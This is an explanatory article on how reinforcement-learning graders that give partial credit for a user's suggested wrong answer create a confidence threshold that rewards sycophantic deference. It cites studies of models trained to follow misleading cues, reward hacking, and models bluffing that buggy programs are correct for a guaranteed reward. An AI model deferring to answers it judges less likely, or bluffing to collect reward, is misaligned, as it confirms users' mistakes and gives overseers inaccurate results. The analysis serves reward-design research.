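# How partial credit for plausible wrong answers shapes what reinforcement-trained models learn

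## Rewards, confidence and suggestions: what a reader needs first

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its attempts. A grader gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and the training procedure makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, use reinforcement learning as a late stage of training, once a model can already write fluent text. In the simplest version, the grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which is called a binary reward. Many graders also give partial credit, which is some reward for wrong answers that have some merit or appear to. What a model learns from partial credit depends on which wrong answers receive it.

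A user asks a model which planet turns fastest on its axis: (A) Earth, (B) Saturn, (C) Jupiter or (D) Neptune. The user adds, "I think it's B." The correct answer is C, since Jupiter turns once in a little under ten hours and Saturn takes about ten and a half. Suppose the model, given all the information it has about the question, assigns a probability of 0.7 to C, 0.2 to B, 0.08 to D and 0.02 to A.

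The user's remark is a cue, meaning anything in the prompt that points to a particular answer, and B is the suggested answer. The model's own answer is C, the most probable option other than the suggested one. The confidence, q, is the probability that the model's own answer is correct, here 0.7. The cue reliability, s, is the probability that the suggested answer is correct, here 0.2. A model that gives B instead of C defers to the user. Sycophancy is the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong.

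Agreeing with a suggestion is not always a fault, though. The honest answer is the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, whether or not somebody suggested it. If the model assigned 0.6 to B and 0.3 to C, C would still be its own answer in the sense just given, but the honest answer would be B.

### How graded answers change a model

A language model answers by sampling, so eight runs of the same question can produce several different answers. The model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. During training, a program repeatedly samples a group of answers to one prompt, has a grader give each a reward, and adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more probable and those with below-average rewards become less probable. This is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method. An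 answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, which some versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the eight samples for the planet question are five Cs, two Bs and a D. Under a binary reward, the average is 0.625, so each C is 0.375 above it and each wrong answer is 0.625 below. If the grader instead gives 0.5 for a B because the user proposed it, the average rises to 0.75. C still scores above average, but its advantage shrinks to 0.25, and B's shortfall also shrinks to 0.25.

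On a harder question, the model might produce no correct samples, say six Bs and two Ds. A binary reward gives all eight samples zero, so no answer beats the average and the model does not change. If B gets 0.5, the average is 0.375, B scores above it, and training makes B more probable. The same partial credit that only slowed the learning of C in the previous group therefore teaches the model the wrong answer in this one.

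The letter c stands for the partial credit, on a scale where a plain wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 1. For example, *wd1* (2025) uses a c of 0.1 when training on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. An expression that hits the target earns 1.0, one that uses the right numbers but misses earns 0.1, and everything else earns 0. Some of the schemes below must first be rescaled to fit this scale.

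### Why designers pay for wrong answers

Correct answers are often rare early in training, so a reward given only for correct answers often has nothing to reinforce. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes training a model with 32 billion parameters on hard competition mathematics, with a binary reward and eight attempts per problem. On roughly 70% of the steps, every attempt failed and the model learned nothing. The run seemed to be failing, and Verma had drafted the order to stop it before noticing that the remaining steps had a healthy average reward of 0.48.

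In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) started from a worse position, with a model that could not solve a family of programming puzzles even in 128 attempts. Binary reward alone produced no progress. Rewarding the share of test cases that a program passed produced some early progress, but this stalled after about 100 steps, with fully correct programs still below 0.01%. Using the two rewards in sequence worked. After a warm-up on partial credit, the team switched to the binary reward. The model had almost no success for about 450 steps, then improved abruptly to nearly complete success.

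That is a good argument for partial credit where the model would otherwise never succeed, but a weaker one where it already succeeds occasionally. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three models on programming problems under both kinds of reward. In their main set-up, the share-of-tests reward sped up early learning, but the finished models solved 40.9% of test problems on a single try, against 40.6% with binary reward. With sixteen tries per problem, the partial-credit model solved 55.6% and the binary-reward model 57.6%. Warming up with partial credit and then switching to binary reward, much as Sun and colleagues had done, brought no clear gain either. Li and colleagues attribute this to the measure itself, since a brute-force program can pass most of the tests, while a nearly correct program that needs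 one small fix can fail many of them.

Designers hand out partial credit in several forms, and they differ in whether they could ever move a model from C to B.

**Points for format.** The multiple-choice training in *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives 2 points for the right option and 1 point for laying out an explanation followed by an answer, even if the option is wrong. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) splits the Countdown reward into 0.1 for format and 0.9 for the answer. B and C earn the same format points if both are well formatted, so these points give the model no reason to prefer B. They can still do harm. Verma describes runs in which the format score climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays at zero, and recommends rewarding format only when the answer is also right.

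Li and colleagues studied a reward equal to the **share of tests passed**, so a program that passes seven of ten tests earns 0.7. *Agnostics* (2025) used a cruder form of partial credit, giving a program 0.2 if it ran without an error but printed the wrong output. During training, the reward from this partial credit grew faster than the reward from correct programs. Some programs printed a fixed string such as "0" regardless of the problem.

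**Near misses.** For numerical answers, *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 3.0 for an exact match, 0.9 for a number within 10% of the truth, 0.5 for one within 20%, and −1.5 for other wrong numbers. Because of the penalty, near misses get more relative credit than the raw scores suggest. If the scores are rescaled so that other wrong numbers earn 0 and an exact match earns 1, the two near misses earn about 0.53 and 0.44.

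**Rubric points.** Where no program can check an answer, a second model can mark it against a list of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, weight each criterion by its label, with 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall, and pay the share of the total weight that the response earns. One of their sample questions asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. By those weights its seven criteria add up to 5.3, and naming the correct solvent accounts for 1.0. A response that names the wrong solvent and satisfies everything else would therefore earn 4.3 of 5.3, or 81%. Few real responses would manage that, since someone who explains the chemistry properly will usually reach the right solvent. Still, the arithmetic shows how large c can become without anyone choosing it. (Gunjal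 and colleagues got better results overall from a variant in which the marker reads the rubric and gives a single overall grade.)

**Reward models that favour agreement.** Developers train a reward model on human comparisons of responses to predict which response people would prefer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested several public reward models on factual questions, using prompts very close to the running example: "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was false. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average than the corrections, which is more than partial credit for a wrong answer.

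The last of these forms is the most relevant to the planet question, because it gives B credit for being the answer the user named, and A or D would not get that credit. The other forms can waste training or reward shallow work, but they train a model to defer to the user only if their criteria happen to favour the suggested answer over the model's own.

Partial credit can limit what a model learns even when no user is involved. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to satisfy two constraints at once, with a reward of 0.5 for each. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one, whereas an all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the model was about equally likely to satisfy either constraint at the start, both reward schemes tended to work.

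### Confidence, calibration and the Brier score

The confidence q is a probability relative to what the model can tell. Jupiter's rotation is a settled fact, and a grader with the answer key has no uncertainty about it, but a model with limited information and computation can still be unsure. Two other quantities are easy to mistake for q. One is how often the policy produces C, which training can push to 99% without giving the model any new evidence about planets. The other is the number a model writes down when the prompt asks how sure it is.

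Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. On four-option questions whose correct answers are spread evenly across the options, a model that guesses blindly and reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

One way to get a forecaster to report what it believes is to score its report against what turns out to be true. The formula for the score is called a scoring rule. It is proper if reporting the true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, observe that such rules encourage a forecaster to assess carefully and to be honest. The idea comes from weather forecasting.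 According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and in 1950 he proposed what is now called the Brier score.

The Brier score is a penalty equal to the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model gives C and its true belief is 0.7.

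- If it states 0.7, it pays 0.3² = 0.09 when right and 0.7² = 0.49 when wrong. The average cost is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.
- If it states 1.0, it pays nothing when right and 1 when wrong. The average cost is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

When the true belief is p and the stated probability is x, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (x − p)². The first term comes from uncertainty, and no report can lower it. The second comes from misreporting and is zero only when x equals p. Here overstatement adds 0.3² = 0.09, which raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30.

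Squaring the distance removes an incentive to exaggerate. If the penalty were the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome, stating 0.7 would give an average penalty of 0.42, and stating 1.0 would give 0.30.

### An honest answer and an honest confidence

A reward can lead a model to give the answer it considers most probable without leading it to report its confidence honestly, or the reverse. The table shows the expected reward for giving each of three options in the planet question, when the model also states the probability it actually assigns to that option.

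| Reward | C (probability 0.7) | B (probability 0.2) | A (probability 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Brier cost alone | −0.21 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Binary minus Brier cost | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The binary reward is highest on average for C, so it favours the honest answer. But that average is 0.70 whether the model states 70% or 100% confidence, so the reward gives no incentive to state confidence honestly. The Brier penalty alone has the opposite defect. For any given answer, it is lowest on average when the model states the true probability, but it is lowest overall when the model gives A, which is almost certainly wrong, and states a confidence near zero.

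Combining correctness and the Brier penalty in one reward fixes both defects. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved that the expected value of correctness minus the Brier penalty is highest when the model gives its most probable answer and reports the true probability that it is right. The last row shows why. If the model honestly reports its probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which grows with p.

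Some proper scoring rules, when combined with a reward for correctness, can favor an answer that is certain to be wrong over one that may be right. The logarithmic score, for example, penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and this penalty has no upper limit. If an answer has a 50% chance of being correct and the model states that confidence, the correctness reward minus the penalty averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer certain to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of zero, scores exactly 0. Damani and colleagues showed that rules with bounded penalties avoid this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

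Partial credit for a suggested answer can undermine honest answers, the one thing that a plain binary reward secures. Suppose the suggested answer, B, earns some reward even when it is wrong, while another answer, C, earns nothing when wrong. Once the model's confidence in C falls below a level called the deference threshold, B has the higher expected reward, even if the model still thinks C is more probable. This raises the questions of when partial credit makes a model defer, which reward shapes keep its most probable answer the one with the highest expected reward, and what changes when the model's confidence is wrong, since real models are seldom well calibrated.

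## How credit for a suggested wrong answer creates a confidence threshold

Suppose a grader pays 1 for any correct answer, c for the suggested answer when it is wrong, and 0 for every other wrong answer. A model that gives its own answer earns 1 with probability q and nothing otherwise, so its average reward is q. If it gives the suggested answer instead, it earns 1 with probability s and c with probability 1 − s, which averages s + c(1 − s). Deferring therefore pays better whenever

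q < s + c(1 − s).

The right-hand side is the deference threshold. In the planet question, s is 0.2 and c is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The model's confidence in C is 0.7, so C has the higher expected reward, 0.7 compared with 0.6 for B. If its confidence in C were 0.55 and its confidence in B were still 0.2, B would have the higher expected reward, even though its confidence in C would be almost three times its confidence in B.

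Both q and s already take the suggestion into account. If the words "I think it's B" give the model some reason to believe B, they raise s and lower q before any credit is added. A model that always gave the honest answer would defer only when q is below s, because the suggested answer is then more probable than its own. Credit raises this threshold from s to s + c(1 − s). When q is between s and the higher threshold, the model earns more by giving the answer it considers less probable.

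The threshold also equals c + (1 − c)s, so credit moves it a fraction c of the way from s to 1. Half credit, for example, moves it halfway. Setting the threshold equal to q and solving for c gives the smallest credit that makes deferring worthwhile, (q − s)/(1 − s). For the planet question as first described, that is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.

The credit can vary, because only its average matters. Suppose a grader mistakes one in ten wrong suggestions for correct answers and gives them full credit. If the model cannot predict which ones, the effect is the same as giving every wrong suggestion a credit of c = 0.1.

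### Special cases

With two options, if the model's own answer is correct with probability q, the suggested answer is correct with probability s = 1 − q. If a wrong suggested answer earns credit c, deferring has a higher expected reward when q < 1 − q + cq, that is, when q is below the threshold 1/(2 − c).

Suppose there are K options and the model spreads its remaining belief evenly over the K − 1 options other than its own answer. Then s = (1 − q)/(K − 1). Substituting this into the inequality and multiplying by K − 1 gives (K − 1)q < (1 − c)(1 − q) + c(K − 1). Collecting the terms in q gives a threshold of (1 + c(K − 2))/(K − c).

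If the model knows the suggestion is wrong, s is 0 and the threshold is simply c.

| Credit c | Two options | Four options, even spread | Ten options, even spread | Suggestion known to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

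The first row gives the honest thresholds. With two options, half credit raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.67. With ten options, it raises the threshold from 0.10 to 0.53, because a suggestion that is one of ten is unlikely to be correct, so nearly all its expected value comes from the credit.

At full credit, the suggested answer earns 1 whether it is right or wrong. The model's own answer can match that expected reward only if the model is certain of it, so the model should always defer. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used an even harsher reward in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, 90% of which included a cue, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, that pointed to a wrong answer. On those questions, only that wrong answer earned any reward. After training,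 the model followed the cues more than 99% of the time. The team had also trained a version to ignore cues before reinforcement learning began, and at that point it followed unfamiliar ones only 2.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning still rewarded only the cued wrong answer, and this version also ended up following the cues more than 99% of the time.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a similar result in a small controlled experiment. Giving a model a reward of 1 for the hinted answer, regardless of the hint's source, led it to follow even a source whose hints carried no information.

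### What the gap costs in accuracy

Suppose the suggested answer has a 25% chance of being right on every question in a large set. The model's confidence in its own answer is spread evenly between 0 and 0.75, the most it can be when the suggestion has the other 0.25. These are open questions rather than four-option ones, because confidence near 0 is possible only when a question has many potential answers. The credit is 0.5.

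The threshold is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. The gap runs from 0.25 to 0.625, which is half the range of q, so half of all questions fall in it. On these questions, the model's own answer is right 43.75% of the time on average, and the suggested answer is right 25% of the time. Deferring therefore lowers accuracy by 18.75 points on these questions, or about 9.4 points overall.

| Rule | Questions deferred | Accuracy | Average reward at c = 0.5 |
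|---|---|---|---|
| Defer when q is below 0.25 (honest) | 33% | 41.7% | 0.542 |
| Never defer | 0% | 37.5% | 0.375 |
| Defer when q is below 0.625 (best paid) | 83% | 32.3% | 0.635 |
| Always defer | 100% | 25.0% | 0.625 |

A developer who watched only the reward would see it rise from 0.542 to 0.635 as the model moved from the honest rule to the highest-reward rule, while accuracy fell by the same 9.4 points. The highest-reward rule is also less accurate than ignoring suggestions altogether. Its reward is only 0.01 higher than that of always deferring, so the model gains very little reward by keeping its own answer, even on the questions it knows best.

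For these questions the loss in accuracy is c²(1 − s)/2, or 0.375c². It grows with the square of c because doubling the credit doubles both the number of questions in the gap and the average accuracy lost on each. The first questions on which the model switches to deferring are near ties, so a small credit reduces accuracy only slightly. The loss is about 0.4 percentage points at a credit of 0.1 and 2.3 points at 0.25. At one third, it reaches 4.2 points, which is everything the honest rule gained over never deferring. At two thirds, the threshold reaches 0.75, the top of the range, and the model defers on every question. The loss is then 16.7 points, and raising the credit further doesn't change it.

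The square relationship depends on q being evenly spread. For most other smooth spreads it holds approximately when c is small, but a set of very similar questions behaves differently. If every question looked like the planet question, with q at 0.7 and s at 0.2, credit would not reduce accuracy until it reached 0.625. Just above that, accuracy would drop from 70% to 20%. A developer who tried a small credit, saw no loss of accuracy and raised it could be surprised by the drop.

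### Chow's reject rule

The comparison behind the threshold is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern recognition system should decline to classify an input. Declining more often reduces errors but also useful answers, and the best balance depends on the penalties for errors and rejections. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for any number of classes. Let the penalty be 1 for a mistake, 0 for a correct answer and d for a rejection. The expected penalty for answering is 1 − q, where q is the probability of the most likely class, so the system should reject when q is at most 1 − d.

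Subtracting each of these costs from 1 gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a mistake and 1 − d for rejecting. Rejecting therefore earns the same reward as a suggestion known to be wrong, with c = 1 − d, and the threshold is again c.

Designers of abstention rewards for language models often penalise wrong answers instead of giving credit for abstaining. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses a reward that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability q of being correct, its average reward is q − λ(1 − q), so answering beats abstaining when q is above λ/(1 + λ). Adding λ to every reward and dividing by 1 + λ restores the scale used here, where a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The credit for abstaining, c, is then λ/(1 + λ), so a penalty of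 1 is equivalent to half credit for "I don't know".

Credit for repeating a user's wrong suggestion creates the same confidence threshold as equal credit for "I don't know", but the user gets a very different response. Suppose one grader gives 0.5 for "I don't know" and another gives 0.5 for repeating a suggestion the model knows to be false. A model that is 40% sure of its own answer scores better on average by taking the 0.5 in either case. "I don't know" tells the user that the model is unsure, so they can look elsewhere, whereas repeating the suggestion confirms their mistake. Counting correct answers would not distinguish the two responses.

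Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study rewards with the second kind of safe option. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a program is correct. It earns r if it calls the program buggy and supplies an input on which the program fails. If it calls the program correct, it earns b without any check by the grader. On a buggy program, falsely answering "correct" always earns b, while trying to find the bug earns r with probability p, so the false answer has the higher expected reward when b exceeds pr. On the scale used here, p is q and b/r is c. They describe this as Chow's rule "with the roles reversed", since the guaranteed reward now goes to a bluff. Comparing b with pr predicted the outcome of most of their training runs.

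A model can follow such a rule without a numerical estimate of q. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule requires only knowing which side of the threshold the probability is on. If the penalty for rejection is 0.2, a system that knows its probability of being correct is above 0.8 should answer, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce threshold behaviour in a model that has never learned to state its confidence. For the same reason, a single decision to defer reveals very little about how confident the model was.

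### Learning to defer to an expert

Chow's reject option is worth the same amount however hard the input is, whereas the value of a suggestion changes from question to question because the suggestion may be right. Offering a suggestion is therefore closer to a problem called learning to defer, in which a program handles some cases itself and passes the rest to a human expert. For example, a program might read routine chest X-rays and send others to a radiologist, who may have information that the program lacks, such as the patient's history.

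Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, assign the combined system a loss of 1 for each wrong decision, whether the program or the expert makes it. They prove that the system makes the fewest errors if it defers whenever the probability of its most likely class is no higher than the expert's probability of being right on that case. In the notation used here, that condition is q ≤ s, the honest threshold. Their program decides whether to defer before it sees the expert's decision, so its q is the probability of the most likely class overall. A language model has already read the suggestion, so its q is the probability of the best alternative.

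Mozannar and Sontag also allow other penalties for deferring. A penalty for using the expert's time makes deferring less attractive and lowers the threshold. Partial credit raises the threshold because it reduces the penalty for the expert's mistakes. If the penalty for a wrong expert answer is 1 − c instead of 1, the average penalty is (1 − c)(1 − s) for deferring and 1 − q for deciding alone. Deferring is therefore better when q < s + c(1 − s), as before. Suppose a radiologist reads 80% of a group of X-rays correctly, and the hospital penalizes its software in full for its own misreadings but only half as much for the radiologist's. To minimize its average penalty, the software should hand over every case on which it is less than 90% sure, including those it would have read more accurately than the radiologist.

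Deferring also affects what a program should learn. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's examples, a program can separate classes only with a straight line, and the data contain two groups of cases that no single line can handle together. The expert is perfect on the larger group. A program trained on its own has to fit both groups and may fail on both. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it leaves the larger group to the expert and fits the smaller one. This division of labour makes sense when the expert really is better.

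Credit for wrong suggestions can also remove the incentive to improve on questions where the model's own answer is more likely to be right than the suggested one. In the worked example, suppose the model could improve its own answer to a question from 30% to 60% likely to be right. Under a binary reward, its average reward on that question would double. With a credit of 0.5, it gains nothing, because 60% is still below the threshold and the suggested answer still earns 0.625 on average.

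*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) recounts how later research extended learning to defer from one expert to several. It also notes that when the program must come from a restricted class, the 2020 training method may miss a perfect program even if the class contains one. The threshold extends easily to several suggestions, since the model compares the average credit for each. Suppose a user's answer has a 20% chance of being right and earns a credit of 0.5 when wrong, while a reference book gives a different answer with a 55% chance of being right and no credit when wrong. The user's answer earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 on average and the book's earns 0.55, so the model does better to give the user's answer.

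### When deferring is right

A binary reward also teaches a model to follow suggestions if they are right often enough. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, trained a model to rate image quality from 1 to 5, rewarding ratings close to the human average and giving no credit for following hints. Each prompt included a hint, a preliminary rating of either 4.50 or 1.50. Before training, switching from the low hint to the high one raised the model's rating of the same image by 0.82 points. In one run, the high hint went with well-rated images and the low hint with poorly rated ones about 90% of the time, and after training the effect grew to 1.37 points. In another run, they shuffled the hints so that they carried no information, and the effect fell to 0.007 points.

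So the same reward strengthened the model's reliance on useful hints and nearly eliminated its reliance on useless ones. When the hints were reversed at test time, the first model's rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.88 to about zero, because the value of s it had learned from the reward suited the training data but not the test data.

Training does not always follow this threshold so neatly. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that could search the web or run Python code, rewarding them only for correct final answers. They attached a meaningless tag to the factual questions, which called for a search, and left the mathematics problems untagged. After training, adding the tag to mathematics problems raised the share on which the agent searched the web by up to 39 percentage points. An ideal learner would not have needed the tag, because it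 added nothing to what was obvious from the question. But an unnecessary search need not make the final answer wrong, and the reward did nothing to discourage the habit. The habit formed only for web search, which the agent had learned to use reliably. When the team instead tagged the mathematics problems during training, the agent made little progress on them and developed no comparable habit of running Python. This experiment tested the choice of tools rather than answers, but it suggests that a cue can gain influence simply by accompanying success.

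Whether a model was right to defer depends on the evidence available to it at the time. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) makes this argument about sycophancy in general, noting that good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and that an unsupported claim is sometimes true. A model that follows a highly reliable source into an error has made a reasonable choice, while one that defers inside the gap has made the worse bet even if it happens to be right.

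Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave four current models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, questions they could already answer, along with a source that endorsed a wrong option. The prompt stated how often the source had been right before, and the models switched to its answer more often when that figure was higher.

However, a model can respond in the right direction and still have the wrong threshold. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests models in 324 scenarios where they work with an imperfect partner and can rely on it, check its work or help it. The prompts specify the costs and how the partner behaves, so the choice with the lowest expected cost can be computed. Seven models made the best choice in 81% to 99% of decisions. In a separate test, each model saw 36 pairs of histories that differed in what they revealed about the partner. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly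 changed or kept its choice between the two histories in every pair, but it made the best choice for both histories in only 86% of pairs. For example, after a partner's success, it bought protection that cost more than it was worth.

The same threshold can also have different causes. A model might defer to a suggestion when its confidence in its own answer is below 0.4 because the suggestion has a 40% chance of being right and earns no credit if wrong, or because it has a 20% chance and earns a credit of 0.25 if wrong. A researcher can tell these apart by varying s, the suggestion's reliability, and measuring the threshold. As s falls to 0, the threshold falls to 0 if wrong suggestions earn no credit, but only to c if they do. If a model repeats a suggestion to which it assigns no chance of being right, the suggestion's value as evidence cannot be the reason.

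*BASIL* (2025) studies the same problem using Bayesian probability, which specifies how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It tested several models on three tasks and found larger shifts towards the user's view than the evidence justified. The harm varied between models, but the extra shift usually increased error significantly in those that already changed their beliefs too much in response to evidence.

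That leaves open whether partial credit might help a model that changes its answers too rarely. Opus 5 seems to be such a model. In another of Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's tests, it adopted a user's suggestion only 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet 5. When a more credible source made the same suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. In half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so Opus 5 was also rejecting corrections it should have accepted.

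Partial credit would make such a model more willing to defer to a suggestion, especially one that is likely to be wrong. It raises the value of a suggestion by c(1 − s), where c is the credit for a wrong suggestion and s is the chance that the suggestion is right. With a credit of 0.5, a suggestion with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.45, while one with an 80% chance gains 0.10.

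## Which reward tables make the most probable answer the best-paid one

Let R(a, y) be the reward for answer a when the correct answer is y. If the planet question offers only Saturn (B), Jupiter (C) and Neptune (D), these rewards form a table of nine entries, with one row for each answer the model can give. A reward of 0.5 for the user's suggestion of B when it is wrong changes only the B row, where R(B, C) and R(B, D) become 0.5.

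| Answer given | B is correct | C is correct | D is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An answer's expected reward is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the probability of its column. With probability 0.7 on C and 0.2 on B, C still has the highest expected reward, but for some other beliefs the most probable answer doesn't.

Economists and statisticians call this problem elicitation: choosing payments so that an informed person does best by reporting truthfully. Lambert and Shoham (2009), in *Eliciting Truthful Answers to Multiple-Choice Questions*, had online questionnaires in mind. A respondent picks one answer about an uncertain event, and the payment depends on that answer and on what later happens. A model that answers without seeing the answer key is in the same position.

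### Regions of belief

With three options, every possible belief is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty in one option, and the centre represents a probability of one third for each option. The closer a point is to the corner for C, the more probable C is.

Under a binary reward, three lines run from the centre of the triangle to the midpoints of its sides, dividing it into three equal regions, one at each corner. Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017), in *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, show this division for a forecaster who earns 1 for correctly naming tomorrow's weather as sun, rain or snow. Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, define such regions for any table. The boundaries are always straight because each answer's expected reward is the sum of its possible rewards weighted by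 their probabilities, and two such sums are equal along a straight line. With four options, the triangle becomes a pyramid and the boundaries become planes.

Giving B half credit when it is wrong moves the boundaries. The boundary between B and C now runs from the point on side BC where C has probability 2/3, instead of 1/2, to the midpoint of side CD. The boundary between B and D is its mirror image. C and D each have the highest expected reward in one sixth of the triangle, and B has it in the remaining two thirds. At the midpoint of side CD, the model assigns B zero probability, yet B has the same expected reward as C and D.

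Some divisions of the triangle do not correspond to any reward table. For example, no table can make a model always give its second most probable answer. D is second in two wedges, one where B leads and one where C leads, and they touch only at the centre. But if an answer has the highest expected reward at two beliefs, it also has the highest at every mixture of them, so its region cannot consist of two such wedges.

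The exact condition is that the regions form a power diagram, a result that *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) extends from a theorem of Lambert and Shoham. A power diagram gives each region a point, called a site, and a weight. Every location belongs to the site with the smallest squared distance minus weight. For the binary reward, the sites are the three corners and their weights are equal, so each belief belongs to its nearest corner. A credit of c for B moves B's site a fraction c of the way to the centre and adds 2c²/3 to its weight. When c is small, B's region grows almost entirely because its site moves.

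A reward table can also leave an answer with no region of its own. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that an answer never needs to be given if another does at least as well whatever the truth is. Full credit for B makes both C and D unnecessary in this way.

### The condition for honest answers

The most probable answer pays best under every belief exactly when the table has this form:

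R(a, y) = g(y) + β if a = y, and R(a, y) = g(y) otherwise.

Here β is a positive number, and g(y) can be any number for each correct answer y.

With such a table, the expected reward for answer a is the sum of p(y)g(y) over all y, plus βp(a). The first term is the same for every answer, so the most probable answer has the highest expected reward.

For the converse, suppose a table always gives the highest expected reward to the most probable answer. For any two answers a and b, let Δ(y) = R(a, y) − R(b, y), which is how much more reward a gets than b when y is correct.

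1. Suppose a and b tie for the highest probability. A tiny shift of belief towards a makes a the best-paid answer, and a tiny shift towards b makes b the best-paid answer. Expected reward changes smoothly with belief, so at the tie itself they must earn the same.
2. Put probability 1/2 on each. Equal earnings mean that Δ(a) + Δ(b) = 0.
3. Now move a small probability ε to a third option z, taking half of it from a and half from b. They still tie for first place, so (1 − ε)(Δ(a) + Δ(b))/2 + εΔ(z) = 0. The first term is zero by step 2, which leaves Δ(z) = 0. So a and b earn the same when z is correct. Since a, b and z could be any three options, all wrong answers earn the same for a given truth. Call that amount g(z).
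4. Step 2 now becomes R(a, a) − g(a) = R(b, b) − g(b). Being right is therefore worth the same extra amount whichever answer is correct. Call it β. It must be positive, because a model that is certain of a has to earn more from a than from b.

Gneiting (2017), in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?*, proved the equivalent result for costs, starting with two categories and building up to more. ("Mode" is the statistician's word for the most probable value.)

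A reward table can meet this condition and still give credit for wrong answers. If every wrong answer gets 0.3 and every correct one gets 1, the gap β between the two rewards falls to 0.7, but the most probable answer still has the highest expected reward. A grader can also give higher rewards when Jupiter is the correct answer, as long as it adds the same amount for right and wrong answers.

If credit favours one wrong answer over another, then under some beliefs a less probable answer will earn more on average than the most probable one. The proof shows how to find such a belief. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, B earns 0.1 when C is correct, and every other wrong answer earns nothing. D should be slightly more probable than B, and C should have as much of the remaining probability as possible while staying below D. For example, the probabilities could be 0.35 for D, 0.34 for B and 0.31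 for C. D then earns 0.35 on average, while B earns 0.34 + 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.371.

With only two options, each truth has one wrong answer, so the requirement that all wrong answers earn the same is met automatically. Credit for agreeing with a suggestion breaks the other half of the condition. The right answer earns 1 more than the wrong one when the suggestion is correct, but only 1 − c more when it isn't, because the wrong answer then earns c for agreeing.

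Unequal rewards for correct answers can give a less probable answer the highest expected reward, even if every wrong answer gets zero. Suppose a grader gives 2 points for "Neptune" when it is correct and 1 point for any other correct answer. A model that assigns probability 0.4 to Neptune and 0.6 to Jupiter then has an expected reward of 0.8 for answering Neptune and 0.6 for answering Jupiter. A designer might create a similar problem by giving extra points for rare or difficult answers.

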